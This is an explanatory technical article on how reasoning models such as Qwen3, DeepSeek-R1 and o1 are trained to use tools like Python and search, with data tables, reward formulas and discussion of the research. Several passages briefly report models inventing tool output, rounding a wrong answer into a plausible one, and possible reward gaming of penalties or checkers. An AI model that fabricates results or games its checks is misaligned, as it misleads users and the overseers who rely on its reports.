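Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, tested the effect of simply giving a reasoning model a tool. They ran three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which are newer than o1-preview and R1, on a set of hard competition problems called BeyondAIME, both with and without a Python interpreter. Two were "thinking" models, which reason at length, and the third was an "instruct" model, which does not.

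| Model | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Pass@4 without tool | Pass@4 with tool | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 66% | 62% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 79% | 68% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 66% | 58% | 1.38 |

The thinking models rarely called Python even though it was available, so the interface cannot explain the missing calls in this case. In 400 attempts, the smaller model made about 28 calls, and the larger model's average rounds to zero.

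Cheng and colleagues show one of the larger model's rare calls. The problem required counting arrangements that are the same under symmetry, so the answer had to be a whole number. The model worked by hand until it reached 2420/32, or 75.625, which should have revealed a mistake. It then wrote one Python program that repeated its faulty assumptions and rounded the result down. The program returned 75, which the model gave as its answer, but the correct answer was 88. A version that Cheng and colleagues had trained to use Python throughout its reasoning solved the problem.

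The choice of problems may explain part of the reluctance. A model that can solve two-thirds of them by reasoning has little need for Python, whereas it would need a tool to find the number of customers in Lyon. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether these models tend to use tools than of whether they can use one when a task requires it.

The thinking models lost accuracy while making almost no calls, and the reason is less obvious. Chance could account for the smaller model's 4-point drop, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points with 400 attempts in each condition, if the attempts are treated as independent. The larger model's 8-point drop is more than twice the standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. That model received almost no tool results, so the most likely cause is the change in the prompt, which now described a tool.

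Other reasoning models have also performed worse after changes to the prompt. Guo and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt consistently made R1 worse, and advised users to describe the problem directly instead. That advice ruled out teaching R1 to use tools through examples in the prompt, as *ReAct* had done with PaLM.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, two thinking models and an ordinary instruct model all lost accuracy when prompted to use Python, which they had not been trained to combine with reasoning. The instruct model lost 11.8 points, more than either thinking model, so the results do not support the paper's conclusion that thinking models, unlike instruct models, lose accuracy sharply when prompted with tools. The reasons for the losses may still have differed. The instruct model called Python more than once per attempt, so poor calls may have caused its errors,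 while the larger thinking model lost accuracy without using the tool.

### Badly formed output

Guo and colleagues mention R1's weak structured output and its lack of tool use under the same heading. The two are related because a function call is structured output. A model that often leaves out an argument or adds a sentence in the wrong place will make unreliable calls.

The scores from different stages of R1's development show how this skill changed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. R1-Zero and R1 started from the same base model, but R1's training alternated between example answers and reinforcement learning, and included ordinary writing and conversation. "Dev" marks R1's intermediate versions.

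| Test | R1-Zero | R1 Dev1 | R1 Dev2 | R1 Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |

R1-Zero almost matched the finished R1 on AIME, but it followed fewer than half of the IF-Eval prompts correctly and did very badly at editing code. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had evidently produced strong reasoning without much ability to follow a required format. R1's broader training largely fixed this. It also raised the AIME score slightly but lowered accuracy on CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school olympiad, from 88.1% to 78.8%. One model can therefore reason at length and produce well-formed output, but its training has to cover both.

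Formatting was a smaller problem by the time DeepSeek released R1. METR reports that R1 "occasionally" returned no call, or several at once, when it should have returned exactly one. METR's harness could tolerate many of these errors because it collected six candidate commands per step. Even if one candidate in five had been unusable, and errors were independent, all six would have failed only about once in 16,000 steps. R1 still did barely better than V3, so something other than malformed commands must have limited it.

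Constrained decoding would not have solved the whole problem either, because it guarantees only that a call is correctly formatted. The Qwen3 thinking models in the Python experiment showed no formatting problems because they made hardly any calls.

### The cost of slow environments

Training a model to use tools requires an environment, which is software that runs the model's calls during training and returns the results. Guo and colleagues say that they did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering tasks because evaluation was slow, and that R1 therefore improved little on V3 in that area.

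During training, R1-Zero produced its attempts in batches of 8,192, and the team used about 650 batches. A program can compare a number with a known answer almost instantly. In a hypothetical case where each attempt instead needed five minutes of software tests, one batch would take 683 machine-hours, or about 41 minutes on a thousand machines, and all 650 batches would add more than 18 days. A team could reduce the delay by letting the model write new attempts while earlier tests are still running. Guo and colleagues propose such asynchronous testing for future versions.

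Slow software tests cannot explain why R1 had no calculator or why it could not request a simple database query, because a calculator returns a result in milliseconds. Guo and colleagues write that an environment for structured output and tool use is "not hard to build", and they expected to fix the problem in the next version.

These statements are consistent if the team had put other work first. Guo and colleagues wanted to see whether reasoning would develop when they rewarded only correct answers, and they deliberately kept other constraints on R1-Zero to a minimum. Tools would have complicated that experiment. The team also wrote that using compilers and search engines during reasoning held "significant promise", so they had not dismissed the idea.

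R1-0528, the update that brought function calling to R1, did involve more training. In a description quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek attributes the update's improvements to additional computation and better algorithms in post-training, but does not say how much of this work concerned tools. The practical gain seems to have been modest. In March 2025, METR put the original R1 at the level of the best models of September 2024. In June, it put DeepSeek's mid-2025 models at the level of the best models of late 2024.

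### An unfinished product

OpenAI's first reasoning models also lacked features that have little to do with a model's ability. o1-preview did not support streaming, which only requires the server to send tokens as the model produces them. The beta version also fixed the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. OpenAI had released an unfinished product and was adding features in stages, so it may not have gotten to function calling yet.

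The launch of o3 shows that a model may be able to use a tool that its API does not yet offer. In ChatGPT, o3 could search the web and run Python while it reasoned. Developers using o3 through OpenAI's API could connect their own tools by function calling, but OpenAI's built-in search and Python tools were not yet available within the model's reasoning there. OpenAI promised them "soon".

Neither OpenAI's launch post nor the R1 paper gives safety as a reason for holding tools back, though it is another possible reason, since a model with tools can do more damage than one that only writes text. The launch post's safety section covers attempts to bypass the model's rules, testing, and agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. The post mentions the missing tools elsewhere, as features still to come.

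Staged release explains the delay in streaming better than the delay in function calling. OpenAI added streaming to the September models but introduced function calling with a newly post-trained model. In the forum thread *When o1, o1-preview, or o1-mini supports tools?*, a developer reported the usual error after the December version began reaching customers, and was told that o1-preview and o1-mini still did not support function calling. OpenAI's later model page, *o1 Preview*, lists function calling as supported, but this is weak evidence that o1-preview ever had it, because the page contradicts the launch post and the developers' reports and gives no date for a change.

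The December model handled tools well. It scored 73.5% on retail tasks and 54.2% on airline tasks in τ-bench, the test with simulated customers, and OpenAI said it significantly outperformed GPT-4o in the company's own function-calling tests. OpenAI gave no τ-bench scores for o1-preview, so it is unknown how much the new post-training contributed. The post-training may have taught o1 to make calls, or only made an existing ability reliable enough to release. OpenAI may also have seen no point in adding the feature to preview models it was about to replace.

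The interface matters less for R1 because DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone could run it in their own harness. In METR's harness, R1 could issue commands and read the results, but its reasoning gave it almost no advantage over V3 in doing so. A harness could easily make up for the missing tool-calling feature in DeepSeek's product, but not for R1's lack of practice with tools during training.

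## How reasoning models are trained to use tools

Developers usually train a model to use tools in two stages. The model first learns to imitate example solutions that contain tool calls. Then, during reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself with working tools. Some teams skip the imitation stage.

### Imitating examples

In imitation training, the model learns to predict, token by token, solutions that use the tool well. It then produces some tool calls that reinforcement learning can build on.

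In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made such examples from ordinary written solutions to mathematics problems. They had people and DeepSeek-R1 remove the bad solutions, then used a prompt to rewrite the rest, replacing manual calculations with Python code and its output. They discarded any rewritten solution with faulty formatting or a wrong answer. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model, on these examples raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 40.9%.

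Imitation is limited because the model learns only to continue the way its examples do. If "Lyon" were spelled the same way in every training example about sales databases, the model would get no practice in noticing three different spellings. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes the move to reinforcement learning as a change of objective, from replicating fixed patterns to doing well on the task itself.

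### Reinforcement learning with live tools

During this stage the model works in the same loop of reasoning, call and result that it will later use with customers. Cheng and colleagues write its situation before step k as a state with three parts, s_k = (x, H_k, E_k), where x is the problem, H_k is the history of everything written so far and E_k is the condition of the sandbox, the isolated computer that runs the model's code. After the model takes an action a_k and the tool returns a result o_k, the state becomes

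s_{k+1} = (x, H_k ⊕ a_k ⊕ o_k, E_{k+1}),

where ⊕ means "followed by". The sandbox is part of the state because it can remember things. If the first call stores a list of customers in a variable, the second can use that variable without building the list again.

The harness pauses the model after each call, so that it cannot make up the result as R1 sometimes did.

The reward for a finished attempt is often 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The training method then has to decide how strongly to reinforce each attempt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, samples several attempts at the same problem and compares them with each other. The advantage of attempt i is

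A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes every token the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 are correct, the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the most influence. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

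Training rewards correct answers, with no separate reward or penalty for using tools. It makes Python calls more likely if the attempts that use them tend to be the correct ones, and less likely if the calls waste space or introduce errors. The model can therefore learn when to call a tool as well as how.

Feng and colleagues used PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing attempts in a group. They also trained a version of the same model without code at either stage.

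| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Imitation with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Reinforcement learning with live code execution raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 26 points over imitation training and shortened its responses by about 40%. The model also began to fix its own code, which the team had not set out to teach. In one case, after an undefined function caused an error, the model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and corrected the code.

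The run with code took 400 training steps and the text-only run took 1,080, but each step takes longer with tools. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) measured 118 seconds per step without tools, 237 with one call allowed per response and 288 with two, because the processors that run the model sit idle while the code runs. Harnesses can recover some of this time by letting each attempt call its tool as soon as that attempt is ready, instead of waiting for the whole batch. In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that this cut the time for generating a batch from 193 to 98 seconds on a web-search task and from 87 to 66 on mathematics.

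### Masking the tool's words

When a model attempts a task with tools, it writes the reasoning and the tool calls, and the tools return the results. If training treated all of this text alike, rewarding a correct answer would also make the returned text more likely, and the model would be learning to write search results itself.

Developers prevent this with a mask, a number m_t that is 1 for each token the model wrote and 0 for each token a tool returned. For one attempt with advantage A, the quantity that training tries to increase is

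J = (1 / Σ m_t) · Σ m_t · min(ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

The ratio ρ_t is the probability the model now gives to token t divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. The clip limits how much the objective can gain from raising a token's probability on one batch of attempts. With ε at 0.2, making a good token more than 20% more likely adds no further gain. Multiplying by m_t removes the tool's tokens from the sum. The model still reads them, so it can learn to respond to tool results without being trained to generate them.

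*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the mask, which excludes retrieved text from the training loss. Small Qwen2.5 models learned to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia while reasoning. Each search returned three passages, and the models earned a reward only for giving exactly the expected answer. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% across seven sets of factual questions with the mask and 34.3% without it. The same model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine averaged 27.6%.

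The mask depends on who wrote the text, not on what the text is about. In *R-Search* (2025), the model reads the documents that a search returns, then copies out or summarises the useful evidence. *R-Search* masks the documents but trains the model on the evidence, because the model chose and worded it.

Jiang and colleagues point out that software can split the same characters into different tokens depending on whether it joins the model's text to the tool's text before or after splitting. If it joins them first, the last characters of a call can merge with the start of the result into a token the model never wrote, which then trains the model on the wrong token. Splitting the two texts separately avoids this.

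### Leaving out the imitation

Search-R1 was trained with a prompt that explained how to request a search, but without examples to imitate. Li and colleagues did the same with Python. They started from base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which had received no post-training, and used GRPO with 16 attempts at each of 28,740 competition problems. The share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% within the first 100 training steps.

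The method probably worked because these base models already wrote code often when a prompt asked for it, as the starting figure of 40% shows. That gave reinforcement learning many different calls to reinforce or discourage. The Qwen3 thinking models that ignored their Python tool would have produced almost no calls to train on.

The larger ToRL model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. Li and colleagues report that this is 14 points higher than the same kind of training achieved without a tool. The exam has 30 problems and the model answered each one once, so it got 13 right, about four more than the model trained without a tool.

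ToRL normally allowed one tool call per response. With several calls, training often collapses. The model's rewards suddenly fall and its output turns into nonsense. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (*SimpleTIR*, 2025) found that simple multi-call training left their model worse at mathematics than training with no tool, even though they had masked the tool's results.

They trace the problem to what the model writes after reading tool output. This output often looks unlike the text the model learned from, and after reading it the model becomes more erratic and picks tokens with very low probabilities. These tokens become part of the input for the next turn, which makes that turn even stranger. In one example, the model wrote normally in its first turn and gibberish in its fourth.

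Improbable tokens are dangerous because the clip doesn't limit the size of the correction when an attempt is bad. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.0001 when the model wrote it, and an update happens to raise this to 0.002. The ratio ρ is now 20. If the attempt was good, with A = +1, the clip caps the token's term at 1.2. But if the attempt was bad, with A = −1, the formula takes the smaller of −20 and −1.2, which is −20. A few such tokens can wreck the model.

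The single reward at the end also causes a problem. If a model reasons well for three turns and fails in the fourth, training discourages all four. Since long exchanges fail more often, the model drifts back to answering in one turn.

Xue and colleagues treat what they call a void turn as a sign that an attempt has gone wrong. In a void turn, the model writes neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer, for instance because it stops halfway through a program. They exclude every attempt with a void turn from the update. Excluding attempts based on low probabilities or high ratios did not stop the collapses. With the void-turn rule, a 7-billion-parameter base model reached 50.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1% for text-only training.

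Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO in their search experiments, but its rewards collapsed after many steps while PPO stayed stable.

Xue and colleagues argue against starting training with imitation, because examples may keep a model from discovering its own strategies. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.9% on AIME 2024 and 49.2% on AIME 2025, while ReTool, which began with imitation, scored 67.0% and 49.3%. The two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5 and trained on different problems, so the comparison is weak evidence either way, but it gives no sign that imitation did harm.

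### Adding tools to a model that already reasons

The models discussed so far were all base or chat models. Cheng and colleagues started with Qwen3 thinking models, which already reasoned well but rarely called Python even when they could. Training such models to use tools is riskier because it may damage their existing reasoning ability. The recipe uses both stages, with most of the work in the first.

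One study compared two open-weight models as teachers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with Python, but they used Python differently. GPT-OSS-120B called it on 99.7% of problems and wrote short snippets, averaging 137 tokens, that built on earlier results in the sandbox. MiniMax-M2.7 called it on 66.4% and wrote longer programs, averaging 325 tokens, that started from scratch each time. A 4-billion-parameter student learned better from GPT-OSS-120B, and its responses were about half as long as when it learned from MiniMax-M2.7. The student could copy GPT-OSS-120B's habits more easily because a small model makes fewer mistakes in a short snippet than in a long program, and it gets the result sooner.

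The choice of problems helped too. Cheng and colleagues kept those that the teacher solved much more often with Python than without. The student scored 75.0% on HMMT 2025, a university-run competition for high-school students, when trained on examples from these problems, compared with 69.6% when trained on randomly chosen ones.

The student then did worse without a tool. Its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its attempts reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, which none had done before. It had learned the routine of writing code and reading the output so thoroughly that it continued even with nothing to run the code. In one attempt it wrote a Python program, invented the output, reasoned from that and wrote another program. It ended by repeating nearly the same line more than 1,500 times until it reached the token limit.

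Cheng and colleagues mixed text-only solutions into the examples, which brought the text-only score back up to 49.0% and barely changed the score with Python. They also removed examples longer than about 16,000 tokens to save computing time. This also raised the HMMT score from 78.3% to 82.5%, perhaps because the student no longer imitated unnecessary length.

The next decision is when to switch from imitating examples to reinforcement learning. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the team tried reinforcement learning from checkpoints (saved copies) taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples, and only the 8-pass checkpoint worked. After one pass, the model called Python often but to little purpose, and reinforcement learning amplified the bad habits until training collapsed. Training from the 16-pass checkpoint also collapsed, even though that checkpoint solved more problems at the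 first attempt than the 8-pass one.

The failure of the 16-pass model is more surprising. Reinforcement learning normally uses a fast program to generate the attempts and another to compute the updates, and the two give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This mismatch was about five times as large for the 16-pass model as for the 8-pass model. Cheng and colleagues think the 16-pass model had begun to copy accidental features of the teacher's writing, which left it more prone to the improbable tokens that make training unstable. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best score would have picked one that could not be trained further. The team instead monitors response length and pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts.

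The reinforcement learning stage used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, on 4,325 very hard problems, each given both with and without Python. Only correct answers earned a reward. Tool calls deliberately earned none, because the problems were meant to be hard enough to make Python worth using.

Training still collapsed at first. To save time, the team had split each batch of attempts into four parts and updated the model after each one. By the second update, the model differed slightly from the one that had written the attempts, which is called off-policy training. Tool results already add text the model did not write, and the extra mismatch apparently caused the collapse. Updating the model only once per batch stabilised training. The 30-billion-parameter model sends each token through only some of its components, and it helped further to reuse the components chosen during generation when computing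 the update.

Cheng and colleagues tested the finished models with eight attempts per problem.

| Model | Python | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | No | 82.5% | 54.3% |
| 4B, after training | No | 79.2% | 58.5% |
| 4B, after training | Yes | 96.7% | 71.3% |
| 30B, before training | No | 88.8% | 65.9% |
| 30B, after training | No | 89.2% | 71.0% |
| 30B, after training | Yes | 99.2% | 82.5% |

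A score of 99.2% on AIME 2025 means 2 failures in 240 attempts, so that exam can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. On BeyondAIME, which is more informative, the larger model gained about 5 points without a tool and another 11.5 with Python. The recipe mostly preserves text-only reasoning but does not guarantee it, since the smaller model lost about 3 points on AIME 2025 without the tool.

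The recipe also helped a model that could already reason with Python. GLM-4.7-Flash, another open-weight model, went from 76.0% to 81.0% on BeyondAIME.

### Rewards for the calls themselves

A reward for the final answer does not show which call was useful, so developers may also add rewards for good calls. Li and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when a response contained code that failed to run. This did not improve accuracy, and they suspect that the model would avoid the penalty by writing simpler code.

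More detailed rewards make sense when the developer wants to teach the calls themselves. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the ToolRL method gives separate credit for the correct tool name, argument names and values. A call that queries the sales database for the wrong quarter would earn part of the reward. However, someone has to supply the correct calls, and a model that finds another good way to do the task gets less credit. *ToolRL* (2025) also rewards correct formatting, and most of its models did slightly worse when formatting counted as much as correctness.

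Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, a paper mainly about why tools help, describe a bonus that went badly wrong. Their model, based on Qwen3-8B, tended to reason in text for a long time and call Python only near the end. They wanted it to call earlier and use code to explore, so they gave correct answers that contained code an extra reward,

R_i = 1 + δ · clip((p_i − mean(p)) / std(p), −c, c).

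Here p_i is the position of the first call in tokens, and δ is a small negative number, so early calls receive slightly more than 1 and late calls slightly less.

If four correct attempts make their first calls at tokens 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,500, the mean position is 2,000 and the standard deviation is about 1,541. With δ = −0.1 and c large enough to have no effect, the rewards hardly differ. GRPO then subtracts their mean of 1 and divides by their standard deviation of 0.1.

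| First call at token | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.097 | +0.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.065 | +0.65 |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 0.838 | −1.62 |

The last attempt is correct, but training now pushes the model away from it about as hard as from a wrong answer. In a group of four with three correct attempts and no bonus, the wrong one would get an advantage of −1.73. Making the bonus smaller does not help. With δ = −0.001, the reward differences and the standard deviation both shrink a hundredfold, so the advantages stay the same.

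The problem arises when every answer in a group is correct. Such a group would have no effect on the model without the bonus, but with it the rewards differ only by the timing of the call, and normalisation scales that difference up to full size. If the group also contained four wrong attempts with a reward of 0, the correct attempt with the latest call would still get about +0.67. As the model improves, groups with only correct answers become more common, so the bonus increasingly dominates training. In Lin and Xu's experiment, the training reward collapsed.

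Their fix, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone. It computes the advantage from correctness first and then adds a limited nudge to each correct attempt that contains code:

A_i = A_correct + clip(δ · (p_i − mean(p)) / mean(L), −k · A_correct, k · A_correct).

L is the length of a response. Because k is below 1, the nudge can never turn a positive advantage negative. In the group of four correct attempts, A_correct is zero, so the nudge is also zero and the group has no effect on training. With four wrong attempts added, A_correct is +1. If the average response is 8,000 tokens long, δ is −2 and k is 0.7, the four correct attempts get advantages of +1.38, +1.25, +1.00 and +0.38. Attempts with earlier calls still get higher advantages, but every correct attempt gets a positive one.

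Training with ASPO stayed stable. The model made its first call at about token 1,000 instead of about token 4,000, and the average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Lin and Xu read many of the responses and found no pointless code written just to earn the bonus.

However, early calls made no measurable difference to accuracy on AIME 2025, although Lin and Xu had hoped they would open up new ways of solving problems. Feng and colleagues also saw calls move earlier during training, even without a bonus for early calls. Developers can therefore steer when a model uses its tools, but using them earlier and more often doesn't necessarily make the model better.

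### Where the training tasks come from

Mathematics suits this kind of training because problems with known answers are plentiful and a Python sandbox is easy to run. Tasks that involve a sales database or a booking system are much scarcer, because each one needs realistic data, working tools and a way to check the result.

Large developers publish less about this training than academic teams do. OpenAI wrote in its launch post for o3 and o4-mini that it used reinforcement learning to train both models to use tools and to reason about when to use them, but it did not describe the tasks or the scoring rules. DeepSeek gave more detail about DeepSeek-V3.2, for which it generated more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts, aiming for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. For the Lyon question, such an environment might contain an invented firm, customer records with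 inconsistent spellings, a query tool and a program that checks answers against the correct count.

Liao and colleagues also have the models create the tasks and the checks. One copy of a small model invents problems, a second solves them with Python, and a third writes programs that check the solutions. The third copy earns a higher reward when its programs reject solutions that software has deliberately damaged. Earlier systems often treated the solver's most common answer as correct instead, which rewards a model for repeating the same mistake. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.0% on seven mathematics tests with Python but no training, and 56.4% after training. The best earlier method reached 52.7%.

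The checking programs also earn reward for accepting the solver's original attempts, including the wrong ones. A checker that spots artificial damage but misses the solver's own mistakes would score well. The improvement on outside tests suggests that this did not ruin the training, but those tests cover subjects where correct answers already exist. For tasks without them, a developer would find it harder to tell whether the model had learned to do the work or only to satisfy the checker.

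## Why a tool extends what a model can solve

Lin and Xu argue that a tool lets a model solve new problems, not just solve more reliably the ones it already solves now and then. Their premise is that reinforcement learning on text alone changes how often a model gives an answer but adds no answers the model couldn't already give. They argue that a tool does add new answers, and that it also lets the model do long computations within a limited number of tokens.

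### What reinforcement learning does without a tool

The evidence for the starting claim comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

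Some of these late successes could be lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared which questions models could solve before and after training, with at least 1,024 attempts at each question in their main comparisons. One small model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Training still made a large practical difference. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, another version of ProRL was right on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the base model, though both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

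*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers an explanation that treats a model as picking from a fixed list of strategies, and training as making it pick the ones with the best average results more often. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of a set of problems and strategy B solves only the other 20%. A base model that picks each strategy half the time solves 50% of the problems on average with one attempt at each, and 94% with four. If training makes it pick A 95% of the time, it solves 77% with one attempt but only 84% with four, because it now rarely tries B.

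Liu proves that every such gain comes with a loss when each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems. The loss can be avoided if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, and a tool might provide such a strategy. Because the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, it can't show that training never creates a new one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can do so when it presents problems in a planned order.

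Lin and Xu state the limit formally. The support of a model with distribution p, given a prompt x, is the set of all outputs it could produce:

supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}.

The argument uses a theorem from an earlier version of the paper by Wu and colleagues. If q is the base model and π is the same model after reinforcement learning, then supp(π) ⊆ supp(q), where supp is the set of outputs with nonzero probability. Training only reinforces outputs that the model produces, so an output with zero probability stays at zero.

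For a real language model, this theorem rules out almost nothing. As Wu and colleagues now point out, the last step of the model's computation gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text the software permits is in the support. Lin and Xu therefore also use empirical support, which leaves out anything less probable than a threshold ε:

supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}.

The theorem doesn't hold under this definition, because training can raise an output's probability from below ε to above it. The claim that text-only training adds nothing new is therefore based on measurements, which include exceptions such as ProRL's 48 questions.

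### A function the model can only guess

To prove that a tool adds answers, Lin and Xu compare the same language model with and without a tool. The problem requires the value H(x) of a random function, which gives each input a randomly chosen string of m bits and always returns the same string for the same input. The tool can look up H(x). Without it, the model has to guess, and it guesses correctly with probability 2^−m. If y* is a complete solution that contains H(x), then

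q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) · 2^−m,

where p is the model with the tool and q is the model without it.

Suppose m is 20 and the model writes this solution 30% of the time with the tool. Without the tool, it would write the solution about three times in 10 million attempts. If ε is 0.001, the solution is in the empirical support only when the model has the tool. Increasing m can make this gap arbitrarily large.

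The proof shows that a tool adds some answers, but it also has to show that the model keeps all its old ones, and it doesn't. Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can always ignore it and write the same text as before. Although it can, a model that calls its tool half the time has less probability left for solutions in plain text. A text solution with a probability of 0.0015 might drop to 0.00075, which is below the threshold.

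The choice of ε determines which answers count as new, and the number of attempts has a similar effect in an experiment. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. For s = 0.001, that probability is 23% with 256 attempts and 98% with 4,096, so the same problem can look unsolvable in one study and solvable in another.

Applying the threshold to single outputs is also a problem, because any particular long text is improbable. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a specific 1,000-token solution has a probability of about 10^−46. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues add up the probabilities of all correct responses to a question and compare the total with the threshold. The argument about the random function still holds, because every correct response has to contain H(x).

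Few real problems are like a random function, though. A model can multiply two long numbers digit by digit, which gives it much better odds than guessing, but those odds fall as the calculation gets longer. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it will finish about 90% of 100-step calculations correctly, 37% of 1,000-step ones and 0.005% of 10,000-step ones. For ordinary computation, a tool's advantage therefore grows with the length of the calculation, from almost nothing to close to the extreme case in the proof.

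### Fitting a computation into the token limit

Working through a problem in prose can also take too many tokens. Checking 10 million numbers at 10 tokens each would take 100 million tokens. A Python loop that does the same takes a few dozen tokens, however many numbers there are. Lin and Xu call this token efficiency. In their experiment, responses were limited to 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 checks in prose.

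They treat solutions that use the same core algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can write at least one version of it that fits within it, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything the tools receive and return. Their second theorem is that a model with a tool has strictly more feasible strategies than one without.

As printed, the theorem requires a single problem size to show this for every budget. That can't be right, since a budget of a billion tokens has room for all 10 million checks in prose. The problem size in the proof depends on the budget, so the proof supports only the weaker claim that for any given budget, some problems are too large to work through in prose. This claim is still useful because every real model has a limited budget.

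The theorem also counts strategies, and a problem may have more than one. A model without tools can use a single division to find that 1,428,571 of the first 10 million whole numbers are divisible by 7. The Lyon question has no such shortcut. Even with every customer's total in the prompt, going through forty thousand totals at 10 tokens each would take 400,000 tokens.

A short program can still take too long to run. A loop over 2^100 possibilities takes no more tokens to write than a loop over a hundred, but at a billion checks per second it would run for about 40 trillion years.

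In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit comes from writing a program or from running it. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and graph search.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 17.2% |
| Writing Python, then working through it in text | 17.4% |
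| Writing Python, then running it | 48.8% |

Writing code made no measurable difference on its own. The whole gain came from having Python run the programs, and this gain grew as the tasks got harder. In 33.1% of cases, Python gave the right answer when the model had worked through the same program and got it wrong. The reverse happened in 1.6% of cases. The models tested were mostly small or older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A stronger reasoning model would probably gain less on the same tasks, because it could work through more of the programs correctly itself.

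A model given a tool will not necessarily learn to use it well. Qwen3's thinking models rarely used the Python interpreter they had. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) describes models that call tools too little or too much, or reason for too long after getting a result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that attempts that use more computation for reasoning and tool use are less likely to be correct. Hard problems could explain part of that pattern, since they lead to both more calls and more mistakes.

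### The Omni-MATH experiment

To test their argument, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to use Python. The training made three passes through 10,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. They then gave the model up to 256 attempts per problem on three test sets. The largest set contained 512 problems whose answers a program could check, chosen from the hardest in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics.

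| Attempts per problem | Omni-MATH, with tool | Omni-MATH, text only | AIME 2025, with tool | AIME 2025, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 51.5% | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 62.7% | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 86.7% |

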